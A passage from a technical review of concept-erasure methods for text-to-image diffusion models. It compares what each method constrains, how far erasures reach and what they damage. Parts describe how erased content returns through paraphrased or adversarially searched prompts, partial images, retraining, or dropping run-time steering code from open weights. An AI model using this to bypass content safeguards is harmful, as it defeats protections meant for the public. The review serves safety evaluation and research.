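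This spread helps when x is another way of asking for a horse, but does damage when x is "donkey". The size of the shift depends only on the text vectors, so a description whose vector has little in common with the vector for "horse" will barely move, even if every picture it produces shows a horse.

### From a passed test to a safety claim

The argument against treating a successful edit as a safety measure has three premises:

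1. Safety concerns every input that someone could give the model.
2. An edit constrains chosen prompts, and researchers test it on a sample.
3. Other inputs can lead to the same content.

Passing an editing test therefore does not establish that a model is safe. A particular edit might happen to make the undesired content impossible to generate, but the test wouldn't show whether it had.

Safety has to hold for every input when the content must never appear or when people will go looking for it. Suppose one prompt in a million brings such content back. A random test of 1,000 prompts has about one chance in a thousand of including that prompt, but people who want the content don't choose prompts at random. For content that is merely unwelcome, the average rate under ordinary prompts is what matters, and a sample measures it well.

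The objectives of TIME and UCE are sums over listed vectors, so as written they constrain only the chosen prompts. Formal statements of erasure often have the same limit. Kim and Qi describe erasure as preventing a concept "across all inputs", but the goal they write down covers only prompts that include the concept.

Under a theorem in Carter, a concept is "perfectly erased" if its name has the same keys and values as a neutral word. Any prompt with the name then gives the same images as the unedited model would give with the neutral word in its place. The theorem doesn't apply to prompts that leave out the name, and its guarantee is weak even for prompts that include it. For example, if "horse" is replaced with "object" in a request for a jockey riding a horse, the unedited model will probably still draw a horse.

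A developer could respond by listing more prompts, and UCE can handle many edits at once, but the developer also has a list of things to keep. Zhang and colleagues prove that if an edited matrix gives exactly the old output for a set of preserved vectors, it also gives the old output for every linear combination of them. They present this as a guarantee of preservation, but it also limits what an edit can erase. If the vector for the racetrack scene were a combination of the vectors for "jockey", "track" and "crowd", and the developer preserved all three exactly, no edited matrix could redirect it. Real phrases won't divide up so neatly, but a longer preserve list still protects more of the text space, including any part of it that produces the target.

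Testing on a sample can miss problems even when the prompts name the target. Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase ten kinds of object, one at a time, and the rate at which a classifier recognised the erased object fell from 78.2 to 2.6 percent on average, and to 0.8 percent for golf balls. When Zhang and colleagues ran UCE under their own test conditions, the rate for golf balls was 56 percent. They attribute this poor result to UCE editing only the last token of names with more than one word. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of that flaw, but it does show how much a good score can depend on the details of a test.

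Other inputs can still lead a model to produce content that has been erased. In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) tested 11 erasure methods on 18 concepts, using a language model to write prompts that evoke a concept without naming it. In one of their examples, a model with Van Gogh's style erased still produced an image in that style when asked for a starry night. That model had been edited with SPM, which adds a small trained module, so the weakness isn't limited to closed-form edits. Kim and Qi also describe automated searches for prompts that bring an erased concept back, and some of the prompts that work make no sense to a human reader.

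UCE has a similar gap on prompts that real users wrote. When Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 of them through a model edited with UCE to reduce nudity, a detector flagged 49 percent fewer images than with the unedited model.

A user can also upload a partial picture, and TIME and UCE don't change the layers that would complete it. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) describes a method that rewrites the cross-attention matrices and then edits self-attention, the layers through which parts of a picture influence one another, to suppress the concept's remaining visual patterns. Liu and Zhang also conclude that current erasure techniques may leave the structures that generate a concept partly intact.

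### The objection that edits generalise

Defenders of editing can fairly object that the toy example uses vectors at right angles, whereas a real text encoder gives related phrases overlapping vectors, and edits spread along the overlap. When Orgad and colleagues edited one prompt to make roses blue, roses in fields and vases turned blue too, while poppies stayed red. Across their test set, generality rose from 12 to 69 percent on prompts not used in the edits. An edit can therefore affect prompts that are not on its list, and this generality is one of the criteria that editors try to satisfy.

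This is a good reason to expect an edit to catch obvious paraphrases, but a much weaker reason to expect it to catch other prompts. Such tests include only related prompts that a researcher thought of, and these tend to be close to the edited phrase, as "a bulldog" is to "a dog". Erasure is weaker for prompts further from the target, and *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that roughly one in four variants got through even with the better methods.

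A developer also cannot just broaden the edit until it covers every description of the target. TIME already lost 22 percentage points of specificity in achieving its generality. Related concepts share visual features as well as words, and Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, argue that existing methods of erasing a concept from attention values fail to separate the target's distinctive features from the visual structure it shares with related concepts. An edit strong enough to cover every distant description of a horse would probably also damage images of donkeys, cows and racetracks.

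To base a safety claim on generalisation, the developer would have to show that every route to the content overlaps with the edit enough to be blocked. Triantafillou and colleagues observe that nobody can list every instance of an unwanted behaviour in practice, so the edit has to generalise. For the same reason, testing a handful of related prompts can't confirm that it has generalised far enough.

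### Where editing is the right tool

These objections don't matter much for the jobs editing was designed to do. Suppose a celebrity has cut her hair and the developer wants new pictures to show it. If three pictures in ten still show the old style, that is a minor annoyance, and a user can fix it by adding a few words to the prompt. Nobody is trying to get around the edit to see the old haircut, and someone who asks for a picture of her as she looked ten years ago should be able to get one.

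The same is true of many biases. Women appeared in 4 percent of the unedited model's images of chief executives, and TIME raised that to 35 percent. Orgad and colleagues score bias from 0, for equal numbers of men and women, to 1, for images of only one gender. Across 35 professions, the average score fell from 0.57 to 0.28.

After edits that made a profession more male, explicit prompts for a woman in that profession still produced women 99.7 percent of the time. This is what a developer wants from debiasing, which should change the default and keep the alternatives available. An erasure edit with the same property would fail, because users could still get the content by slightly rewording their prompts.

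Gandikota and colleagues adapted UCE to balance the gender ratio of many professions at once. Their program generates sample images, counts the men and women, and adjusts the target outputs. Once a profession is within five percentage points of the desired ratio, it goes on the preserve list so that later edits won't disturb it. On a similar scale, this lowered the average score from 0.67 to 0.22, which corresponds to a split of 61 to 39. TIME scored 0.44.

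Sampling suits this goal because the goal is a proportion. Gandikota and colleagues used 250 images per profession, enough to estimate the share of women to within about six percentage points. But if none of 250 images contained the content targeted for removal, its rate for those prompts could plausibly still be as high as about 1.2 percent.

Debiasing edits are also imperfect. TIME reduced the share of women in images of teachers from 85 percent to 35 percent, well below an even split. Combinations of words can also bring a bias back. Gandikota and colleagues found that "a person" produced men in half of 100 images, while "a successful person" produced men in 88. A developer who notices such a problem can run another edit in under a minute, and the harm in the meantime is some unrepresentative pictures.

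## Methods built for erasure, and what each one constrains

TIME and UCE give certain text a new visual meaning. Researchers have also designed methods specifically for erasure, some of which change much more of the model. Most erasure methods train the model to minimise an objective, a measure of how far its behaviour is from what the developer wants. As with TIME and UCE, the objective constrains the model's behaviour only on the inputs that appear in it.

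### Training towards a substitute

Many later methods build on Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). ESD needs the target's name but no pictures of the target, because a frozen copy of the original model supplies the training signal. The program partly generates a picture from the name, c, and asks the frozen copy for two noise predictions, one with the name and one with an empty prompt. It then trains the new model so that its own prediction for the name matches

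ε₀(z_t, t, ∅) − η[ε₀(z_t, t, c) − ε₀(z_t, t, ∅)]

Here ε₀ is the frozen copy's prediction and η sets the strength. This is the guidance formula with a negative scale, s = −η. The bracketed term is the change that the word "horse" makes to the prediction. The minus sign reverses that change, so the trained model moves away from horses when someone asks for one. A negative prompt does something similar at run time, but ESD stores the effect in the weights.

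The reasoning behind ESD is more ambitious than its training. It starts from a distribution in which a picture x becomes less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the target:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

The left side of this formula contains no prompt, so a model that followed it would rarely draw a horse, whatever the prompt. But training applies the formula only when the prompt is c, so it doesn't constrain the model's prediction for "a jockey at the racetrack" or for an empty prompt.

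The weights the developer trains determine how far the effect spreads. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u changes the rest of the denoising network. Gandikota and colleagues observed that self-attention layers help draw a car whether or not the prompt contains the word "car". They therefore recommend ESD-x for an artist's name and ESD-u for nudity, which often appears when users haven't asked for it.

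They tested ESD-u on I2P (short for "inappropriate image prompts"), the same 4,703 user-written prompts used to test UCE. The number of images with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134. Many I2P prompts don't mention nudity, so the erasure affected more than the one word in its objective. This happened because different prompts share the same weights. Since the objective doesn't require this wider effect, its extent is hard to predict. When the researchers erased churches, a classifier still recognised a church in 54 percent of images, compared with 74 percent before. In some of these images, the crosses were gone but the building remained.

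A higher η removes more of the target but does more damage. Raising it from 1 to 10 increased nudity removal from 83 to 92 percent, but also increased the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects from 7 to 34 percent.

ESD doesn't specify what the model should draw in place of the target. Concept Ablation, from *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023), has the developer choose an anchor, which is a broader or similar concept. For Grumpy Cat, a cat that became famous online, the anchor is "cat". ChatGPT writes 200 prompts about cats, the generator makes 1,000 pictures from them, and the program changes "cat" to "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt. Training then minimises

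‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c_anchor) − ε_θ(z_t, t, c_target)‖

on noisy versions of the cat pictures, holding the first prediction fixed. A second term trains the model on the cat pictures with their original prompts, so that cats in general survive. The whole process takes about five minutes.

Concept Ablation covers more wordings than ESD, but every target prompt still names the target or closely paraphrases it. This suits one of the tasks Kumari and colleagues used it for, stopping a model from copying particular training pictures, because such copies tend to appear in response to particular captions. Across eight memorised pictures, the share of outputs that closely matched the original fell from 60.1 to 0.3 percent.

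It is less suited to an artist's style. A request for a starry night painting still produced a Van Gogh, as it did with SPM. Kumari and colleagues suggest erasing such a phrase once someone discovers it, but acknowledge that they can't rule out other distant prompts that do the same.

What a method erases also depends on the pictures used in training. Concept Ablation compares the two predictions on half-finished pictures of cats, so it doesn't constrain what the model does with a half-finished picture of Grumpy Cat. When Kumari and colleagues trained on pictures of the target instead, the method removed some famous paintings that it had previously failed to remove, but it did worse on specific characters.

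Gandikota and colleagues are right that ESD leaves no filter to delete, but users with access to the weights can still train the model further. They wrote that even these users could not circumvent ESD, while Kumari and colleagues concede that their own, similar method does not stop such users from reintroducing the concept.

### Making target images less likely

A more direct approach is gradient ascent, which raises the model's error on captioned pictures of the target, where ordinary training would lower it. Kumari and colleagues tried this for comparison, with a penalty on large changes to the weights. As training continued, the model began to produce noisy images, and related concepts deteriorated. Erasing the robot R2-D2 this way harmed pictures of BB-8, another Star Wars robot, more than erasing it with Concept Ablation did.

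This is likely because the objective rewards errors of any kind. A network can predict noise badly in many ways, and most of them also spoil other pictures. Gradient ascent doesn't cover more inputs either, because it raises the error only on target pictures paired with target prompts.

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, went about it indirectly. They first fine-tuned a copy of the model to produce the target. The task vector τ is the resulting change in the weights, and they subtracted a multiple of it from the original weights θ₀:

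θ_new = θ₀ − ατ

The main advantage of this formula is that it contains no prompt. Pham and colleagues were aiming for something close to the any-prompt claim. They measure safety by how complex an input must be (for example, how long a prompt) to produce the target with more than a small probability.

Nobody can compute how likely the worst input is to produce erased content in a full-size generator, so one experiment tested erasing the digit 0 from a toy model that draws handwritten digits. The model's "prompts" are lists of eight numbers, so a whole grid of possible inputs could be searched. After the model was fine-tuned to draw other digits when asked for a 0, other inputs still produced zeros with high probability. Subtracting a task vector made the worst input less likely to produce a zero at every level of complexity searched.

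On Stable Diffusion, ESD blocked the Van Gogh style for input vectors near the vector for "Van Gogh", but a search further away found vectors that still produced it.

Subtraction assumes that reversing a change in the weights also reverses its effect, which is not guaranteed in a neural network, although the toy result is encouraging. The developer also has to choose an α large enough to remove the target but small enough to avoid damaging the whole model. Pham and colleagues choose it by searching for a varied set of input vectors that produce the target and testing the edit on them. Tuning therefore depends on specific inputs, even though the formula doesn't include any.

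### Searching for what the first erasure missed

If an objective covers too few prompts, a program can look for more. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, automated this search in a method called RECE. It begins with a UCE edit, which changes the cross-attention matrices from W_old to W_new. It then looks for a text vector c′ that has the same effect on the edited model as the target's name, c, had on the original. To find it, RECE minimises

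Σ ‖W_new c′ − W_old c‖² + λ‖c′‖²

where the sum runs over all the edited matrices. The solution is a single formula, as in UCE. RECE then erases c′ with another UCE edit and repeats the cycle, three times in the case of nudity. The second term keeps c′ small, because erasing the unrestricted vector badly damaged unrelated pictures. The whole procedure takes about three seconds.

The toy model of horses and cows shows how this helps. After the first edit, "horse" produced a cow but "a jockey at the racetrack" still produced a horse. RECE's formula takes only the old and new matrices and the vector for "horse", and returns a vector that points in almost exactly the same direction as the one for the racetrack description. The next edit then makes that description produce a cow too, although no one supplied it.

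The toy model has only one other route to a horse, but a real model has many, and each round of RECE finds one vector per concept. RECE still improves considerably on a single edit. On I2P, Gong and colleagues counted 646 exposed body parts in images from the unmodified model, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. Like UCE, RECE changes only the cross-attention matrices.

During training, AdvUnlearn searches for a prompt close to the target's name that makes the current model respond as the original did to the name, and then applies ESD's objective to that prompt. According to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), AdvUnlearn also penalises changes on a set of retained prompts, and it resisted hostile prompts best when it trained the text encoder instead of the image network. This leaves the image network unchanged, though,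 so anyone can restore an open-weight model by pairing that network with an unedited text encoder.

*VisualErase* describes STEREO as alternating between searching for input vectors that recover the target and erasing it again. *SuMa* (2025) reports that STEREO withstood an attack that still worked on AdvUnlearn, but that STEREO somewhat reduced image quality.

These searches all start from a particular word for the target. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *AEGIS* whether one prompt can represent a whole concept. They used ESD to erase the word "nudity" and measured how much the model's noise predictions changed for that word and four related ones. The predictions changed a lot for the erased word and its closest synonym, but only a little for the other three. The ESD model still produced nudity 20.4 percent of the time on ordinary prompts that always produced it in the unmodified model.

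Erasing one word was therefore not enough. Li and colleagues suspect that the words for a concept form a cluster, and that erasing a word near the edge leaves much of it intact. To find a vector near the centre, AEGIS adjusts one until the original model responds to it much as both the original and the current model respond to the target's name. It then uses that vector in the bracket of ESD's formula. This change alone cut ESD's rate on the ordinary prompts from 20.4 to 6.4 percent and AdvUnlearn's from 15.5 to 1.4 percent.

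The improvement supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. It also may not extend to the racetrack description, which isn't a synonym for "horse" and might lie well outside the cluster. AEGIS and the other search-based methods search only text inputs, so they don't cover partial images.

### Steering during generation

A developer can also leave the weights alone and correct the model's calculations at every step. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, introduced an early and influential version, and created I2P to test it. Their method describes unwanted content in a text of 20 terms, which range from harassment and nudity to weapons and theft. At each step the network makes a third noise prediction from this text, c_S, and the program combines all three:

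ε(z, ∅) + s × [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅) − γ], where γ = μ × [ε(z, c_S) − ε(z, ∅)]

The term γ pushes the picture away from the unwanted content. The program sets μ separately for each number in the latent, and sets it to zero wherever the user's prompt doesn't seem to lead towards that content. A picture without such content should therefore change very little. The program can also wait several steps before correcting the picture, which preserves its composition but allows more unwanted content to form.

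The correction applies to every prompt regardless of wording, so it covers much more than a list does. Its accuracy depends on how well the model's response to the 20 terms matches the content the developer wants to avoid. The model also has to retain what it learned about that content, because the program uses it to work out which way to steer. In Gong and colleagues' comparison, a medium-strength version left 354 of the 646 exposed body parts.

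Newer methods steer the network's activations, which are the numbers that pass between its layers. *RASteer*, from October 2026, works on the output of the cross-attention layers. It first runs pairs of prompts with and without a concept and takes the average difference in activations as the concept's direction, d. During generation it changes each activation a to

a − β max(⟨d, a⟩, 0) d

where ⟨d, a⟩ measures how far the activation points in the concept's direction and β sets the strength. An activation that points the other way stays as it is.

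Related concepts share directions, so erasing one can alter another. When CASteer, an earlier method that uses the plain direction, was used to erase the video-game character Sonic, it also turned the cartoon dog Snoopy into an ordinary dog. It wrongly corrected 65 percent of Snoopy's activations and missed 21 percent of Sonic's.

RASteer computes directions for the concepts to be kept and measures the overlap o, the share of the direction for the concept to be erased that is shared with them. Before steering, it removes a fraction 1 − o of the shared part. With an overlap of 0.8, for example, it removes only 20 percent, because removing more would leave too little of the direction to steer by.

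On I2P, RASteer cut the number of exposed body parts that a detector found from 612 to 13, a better result than CASteer's 24 or RECE's 83. Feet, bellies and armpits account for 326 of the original 612, so the count doesn't measure how many images were explicit. Readers also can't compare totals across papers, because the ESD, RECE and RASteer papers report 796, 646 and 612 for the same unmodified model and prompts.

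RASteer leaves the weights fixed, which the paper presents as an advantage because an operator can switch an erasure on or off, or combine several. That flexibility benefits a company that runs its own service, but leaving the weights fixed is a serious weakness for an open-weight model. Like a filter, the steering runs as code alongside the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can omit the steering code and get the original model without retraining or searching for unusual prompts.

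### Using pictures as the target

The methods above all define the target with words at some point. VisualErase, also from October 2026, defines it with pictures. For each picture that shows the target, an image-editing program makes a counterpart without it. The counterpart might be a clothed version of a nude figure, a different face on a celebrity's body, or a realistic version of a scene in Van Gogh's style. If z_src and z_ref are the latents of the two pictures, the program adds noise ε to the first and trains the model to predict

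ε + (α_t / σ_t)(z_src − z_ref)

where α_t and σ_t are the amounts of picture and noise in the mixture. Predicting ε alone would restore the original picture. The second term makes the model treat the difference between the two pictures as noise too, so denoising leads to the counterpart. Wherever the pictures agree, the second term is close to zero and the model learns nothing unusual.

VisualErase applies this objective twice, once with the picture's caption and once with an empty prompt. The empty prompt matters because the guidance formula uses the model's prediction for it at every step, and ESD's objective doesn't constrain that prediction. VisualErase also changes how the model continues a half-finished picture that already shows the target, so it comes closer to meeting the any-input claim than the word-based methods do. In tests on three targets, the most successful of seven attacks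 recovered the target in 8 percent of attempts.

The objective still covers only noisy versions of the training pictures. Training used 109 pairs for nudity and 50 for a celebrity, so the method relies on the model to generalise from them. It also needs pictures that show the target. These are easy to collect for Van Gogh, but a developer would generally have no lawful way to collect sexual images of children. Methods that need only a name or a description avoid this problem.

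### Newer kinds of generator

Most of this work used Stable Diffusion, and newer generators need different tools. *GEM* adapts the substitute approach to FLUX, whose network predicts a velocity instead of noise. For a target prompt c and a harmless alternative ĉ, GEM measures two distances on the same half-finished picture:

d_pos = ‖v_θ(c) − v₀(ĉ)‖ and d_neg = ‖v_θ(c) − v₀(c)‖

Here v_θ is the trained model's velocity and v₀ is the original's. The first distance shows how far the model is from the harmless response, and the second how far it has moved from its old one. Training minimises

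max(0, d_pos − η d_neg)

so it pulls the prediction towards the first and pushes it away from the second. Concept Ablation only pulls, and ESD pushes without a chosen alternative. GEM trains on the early steps of generation, up to the tenth for nudity, and finishes in under four minutes.

With η set to 1, as it is for nudity, the method's objective reaches zero once the prediction is at least as close to the harmless response as to the old one. Training can move the prediction past that halfway point, but the objective doesn't require it.

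GEM nonetheless outperformed the older methods. With plain requests for nudity, a detector flagged 77 of 100 pictures from unmodified FLUX, 73 after UCE, 56 after ESD and 10 after GEM. On another set of risky prompts, GEM reduced the share flagged from 51.6 to 19.6 percent. The tests also included prompts that others had designed to defeat Stable Diffusion's protections, but no attempts to get around GEM specifically.

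Other researchers are trying different objectives for the same kind of generator. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure as a reward for the model to maximise, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a training-free method that looks for concepts as directions in the velocity.

Autoregressive generators differ even more. They produce a picture as a sequence of small patches, much as a language model produces text. *EAR* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied Janus-Pro, an open model of this type, and found that ESD transferred badly. Applying ESD to randomly chosen patches degraded the pictures, and erasing the word "nudity" had no effect on prompts with the word "naked". The paper attributes this partly to Janus-Pro's language model, which separates meanings more finely than CLIP does.

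EAR keeps the general form of ESD's objective but replaces the empty prompt with a substitute prompt that matches the original except for the target. Most patches in a picture are unrelated to the target, so EAR adds up the error over a window of neighbouring patches and ignores any window where the error is small. The best window size was 100 patches for nudity and 24 for Van Gogh's style.

Among 1,539 prompts that hint at nudity, often through metaphor, the share that produced nudity fell from 57.7 to 24.8 percent, but image quality suffered badly. FID, a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, rose from 25 to 50. Fan and colleagues had more success erasing churches and Van Gogh. Detection fell from 100 percent to 11 percent for churches and 8 percent for Van Gogh, with much less damage to image quality.

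### How far each objective reaches

The table lists the strongest claim that each method's objective addresses, whether or not the method achieves it. "In part" means that the objective includes only some inputs of that kind. None of the objectives covers later training, so none addresses the claim about retraining with few resources.

| Method | What changes | Inputs covered | Strongest claim addressed |
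|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Cross-attention weights (ESD-x) or the rest of the denoising network (ESD-u) | The target's name | Listed prompts |
| Concept Ablation | Usually cross-attention weights | Prompts that name or paraphrase the target | Listed prompts |
| Gradient ascent | Chosen weights | Target pictures with their prompts | Listed prompts |
| Task vectors | All or some of the image network's weights | No particular prompt, though tuning uses a sample of inputs | Any prompt |
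| RECE | Cross-attention key and value matrices | The target's name and the vectors found in each round | Any prompt, in part |
| AdvUnlearn | Usually the text encoder | Hostile prompts close to the target's name | Any prompt, in part |
| STEREO | Model weights | Input vectors found by repeated search | Any prompt, in part |
| AEGIS | Denoising network | Hostile prompts, steered away from the centre of the concept | Any prompt, in part |
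| Safe Latent Diffusion | Calculations at run time | Every input, while the code runs | Any input, in a closed service only |
| RASteer | Activations at run time | Every input, while the code runs | Any input, in a closed service only |
| VisualErase | Attention layers, or selected other weights for nudity | Noisy target pictures, with their captions or no text | Any input, in part |
| GEM | A small set of added weights in FLUX's attention layers | Target prompts, early in generation | Listed prompts |
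| EAR | The first five layers of Janus-Pro | Target prompts paired with substitutes | Listed prompts |

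## How far an erasure reaches, and what it damages

A developer who wants to erase horses first has to decide what counts as a horse. Presumably ponies and foals count and donkeys don't, but rocking horses and centaurs are debatable. If the erasure is too narrow, the model can still generate part of the target, and if it is too broad, it causes collateral damage, which is harm to pictures the developer wanted to keep. Strengthening an edit tends to reduce the first error and increase the second, so measuring either one alone isn't very informative.

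### Narrow and broad targets

It is easiest to decide what to erase when the target is narrow, such as Snoopy, who has one name and looks much the same in every picture. An artist's style is harder. Van Gogh's style can return after erasure in a picture of a starry night, which Fuchi and Takagi attribute to how often the two occur together, but a developer can hardly erase the night sky as well.

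A broad target such as violence has many names and appearances, including fistfights, battlefields and riots. Blood also appears in images of surgery, and weapons appear in museum displays. Nudity shares bare skin with swimwear, classical sculpture and medical illustration, which many services allow. *GrOCE* (2025), which uses a graph of the relations between concepts to erase them, describes the concepts inside diffusion models as entangled regions with fuzzy boundaries that a straight line can't always separate.

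*Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that treating a broad concept like a narrow one can leave parts of it intact. Two recent methods aimed at violence suppressed bloodshed but left gunfights and riots. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the usual practice of representing a concept by a single signal, so they use several prototypes, one for each typical form of the concept.

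The search for prototypes starts with 400 prompts that involve the concept, each paired with a near copy that leaves it out. The generator makes four pictures from each prompt, using the same starting noise for both members of a pair. CLIP turns every picture into a vector, and subtracting the "without" vectors from the "with" vectors shows what the concept added to each scene. A clustering program sorts these differences into groups, and the centre of each group becomes a prototype. The last step is to search for text vectors that match each prototype, so that the generator can use the prototype like a prompt.

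When a user types a prompt c, the program finds the most similar prototype, p. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, every denoising step uses

ε(z, ∅) + s × [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)] − β × [ε(z, p) − ε(z, ∅)]

The first two terms are ordinary guidance. The third steers away from the prototype with strength β, so the method amounts to a negative prompt chosen for each request.

Cai and colleagues used 16 prototypes for broad concepts, two for a cartoon character and one for an artist's style. On the I2P prompts, the prototypes reduced the share of pictures that a detector flagged as inappropriate from 35.6 percent for the unmodified model to 5.2 percent. The figures for ESD and RECE, taken from an earlier paper, were 12.2 and 8.5 percent. For violence alone, the prototypes reduced the rate from 40.1 to 5.8 percent.

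The wider reach also caused damage. As the number of prototypes for sexual content rose from one to 16, the detector found less nudity, but the pictures matched their prompts less well. Still larger sets recovered much of the match. The model's other pictures drifted further from the originals than with simpler methods. Its FID score, where lower means less drift, was 45, compared with 33 for ESD and 38 for RECE.

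The threshold now determines which prompts the method corrects. It misses a prompt that doesn't resemble any prototype closely enough, and lowering the threshold to catch that prompt would also affect more prompts that are harmless. Like other run-time methods, this one can't protect an open-weight model.

### Testing for both errors

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) had already reported benchmark results in which erasure methods failed to fully preserve the quality of content they should leave alone. The Side Effect Evaluation benchmark (SEE), from *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, uses the same set of prompts to measure both how far an erasure reaches and what it damages.

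SEE covers 79 everyday objects in 11 classes, such as vehicles and furniture. Each object appears alone and with every combination of up to one size, one colour and one material, from "car" to "small red wooden car". That gives 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. Erasing "car" should stop all 64 car prompts from producing cars, while prompts for other objects should work as before.

The researchers tested six methods on Stable Diffusion: ESD, UCE, RECE, AdvUnlearn, SPM, and MACE, which is meant for erasing many concepts at once. They generated four images per prompt, or 20,224 per model, and had CLIP and three visual question-answering models check whether the requested object was there. These are the rates according to CLIP:

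| Model | Target and its variants still appear (lower is better) | Content to keep still appears (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% |

The other three checkers gave similar results. Across all four, the target still appeared in about 23 to 35 percent of images, and accuracy on the content meant to be kept fell to between 53 and 68 percent.

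These averages don't show how the results changed gradually with distance from the target, which the researchers measured by the similarity of the text vectors and by the number of adjectives that differed. Variants far from the target survived most often. For example, models that had lost "a bird" still drew a red bird. Among the concepts that the models were supposed to keep, those closest to the target were damaged most. After the researchers erased "blue couch", none of the models could draw a blue chair. The effect of an edit seems to fade with distance from the edited phrase, but a developer needs it to stop at the edge of the concept.

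RECE is a UCE edit with extra rounds of erasure, so comparing the two gives an idea of how much preservation is lost when an erasure reaches further. The extra rounds removed another 7 percentage points of the target, but also 9 points of the content to keep. Not every failure in the table reflects this trade-off. SPM did worse than UCE on both measures, so a developer could improve both by switching from SPM to UCE.

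Erasing a whole class by its name, such as "vehicle", did little to stop the model from drawing particular kinds, such as cars or buses. The unedited model drew a vehicle for 95.7 percent of prompts that named a particular kind. After "vehicle" was erased, the rate was still between 91.6 and 95.4 percent, depending on the method. In seven of the 11 classes, more than 80 percent of images still showed the erased class with every method. (The paper's introduction counts six such classes, and its discussion of the results counts eight.) Erasure worked best for kitchen items and indoor objects, but at least 57 percent of those images still showed the erased class with every method.

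This fits what Cai and colleagues found for violence. "Violence", like "vehicle", is a general word that people rarely need, because they can ask for a particular kind.

A developer could try erasing every variant as well. When the researchers erased "couch" and its 63 variants all at once, the models still drew couches. Erasing the variants one after another worked much better, although models edited with RECE and MACE still drew something like a couch. A long series of edits may also do more collateral damage, and the developer would first have to list the variants, which is much harder for violence than for couches in three colours.

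SEE covers only objects with simple attributes, which recognition models can check reliably. Its percentages therefore don't apply to nudity or violence, where even deciding what counts as part of the target concept is harder.

### Attributes that move to other objects

Erasing an object can also change how the model draws the rest of the scene. Suppose a developer erases couches from a model, and a user then asks it for a blue couch and a potted plant. The couch may disappear, but "blue" is still in the prompt, and the model may draw a blue plant. Researchers call this attribute leakage.

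Image generators sometimes give one object's attribute to another even before anything is erased. In SEE, the unedited model gave the target's attribute to the other object in about 36 percent of images. After erasure, the rate rose to between 52 and 62 percent. It was lowest with UCE and highest with SPM and ESD.

The attention maps suggest why. In one example, the unedited model's attention to the word "wooden" fell on a bench. The edit changed the meaning of "bench", which left "wooden" with no bench to describe. That attention moved to a bird, which came out wooden.

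*Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) addresses leakage and the use of subclasses to evade erasure. It extends Semantic Surgery by using a hierarchy to find terms that refer to the target, such as "car" when the target is "vehicle", and by adjusting the words attached to the removed object. This reduced the side effects and broadly preserved image quality. Because the method works only on the text, misidentifying which words refer to the target makes the erasure fail.

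### Which neighbours suffer

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, mapped collateral damage concept by concept. They chose 25 concepts in five groups: dog breeds, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased the concepts one at a time, generated 500 pictures of each concept, and had a classifier identify them. The damage that erasing concept e does to concept j is

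Δ(e, j) = G₀(j) − G_e(j)

where G₀(j) is the share of pictures in which the classifier recognises j before the erasure and G_e(j) is the share afterwards. These values form a graph, in which each concept is a point and each Δ is the strength of a link.

Erasing a concept does most of its serious damage to other concepts in the same group. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, damaged the other four breeds and left most other concepts almost untouched. Erasing one concept may also harm a second more than erasing the second harms the first. A developer who finds that the second concept can be erased without harming the first therefore can't assume that the reverse is safe.

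Bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells) and oboes were exceptions to this pattern. The model drew them worse whatever the researchers erased, including Taylor Swift and Van Gogh. Before editing, it drew both correctly only about 60 percent of the time, compared with nearly 100 percent for most of the other concepts. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the easily damaged concepts were bell cotes and projectors. Weakly learned concepts seem easy to disturb, so a test that checks only popular subjects could miss much of the damage.

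The finding that damage is mostly local seems to conflict with SEE, where models failed on a third to nearly half of all the content they should have kept. The difference may come from the prompts. SEE attaches the same few colours, sizes and materials to every object, which makes "red bus" much closer to "red car" than "bus" alone would be.

Bui and colleagues also varied what the model learned to draw in place of the target. Replacing a concept with a synonym did the least damage but also erased the least, since a "waste collection vehicle" looks just like a garbage truck. An empty prompt or an unrelated concept erased the target but did more damage to related concepts. The best substitute was a closely related concept that isn't a synonym, such as a moving van for a garbage truck. This is plausible because the model has to change less to replace a garbage truck with a van than to replace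 it with whatever it draws for an empty prompt.

Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, searches for such a substitute automatically. For a target e and a possible substitute c, it solves

min over θ, max over c: ‖ε_θ(e) − ε₀(c)‖² + λ‖ε_θ(c) − ε₀(c)‖²

where ε₀ is the original model's noise prediction, ε_θ is the edited model's, and λ balances the two terms. The search for c makes both terms large. A large first term rules out synonyms, and a large second term picks out a concept that the edit is disturbing, which is usually a close neighbour. Training then adjusts θ to make both terms small, so the model draws the substitute when asked for the target and still draws the substitute properly when asked for it.

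This works well for dog breeds and trucks, where the closest related concept is harmless. For nudity, the closest concept that isn't a synonym may also be something the developer would rather not generate.

### Sparing the neighbours

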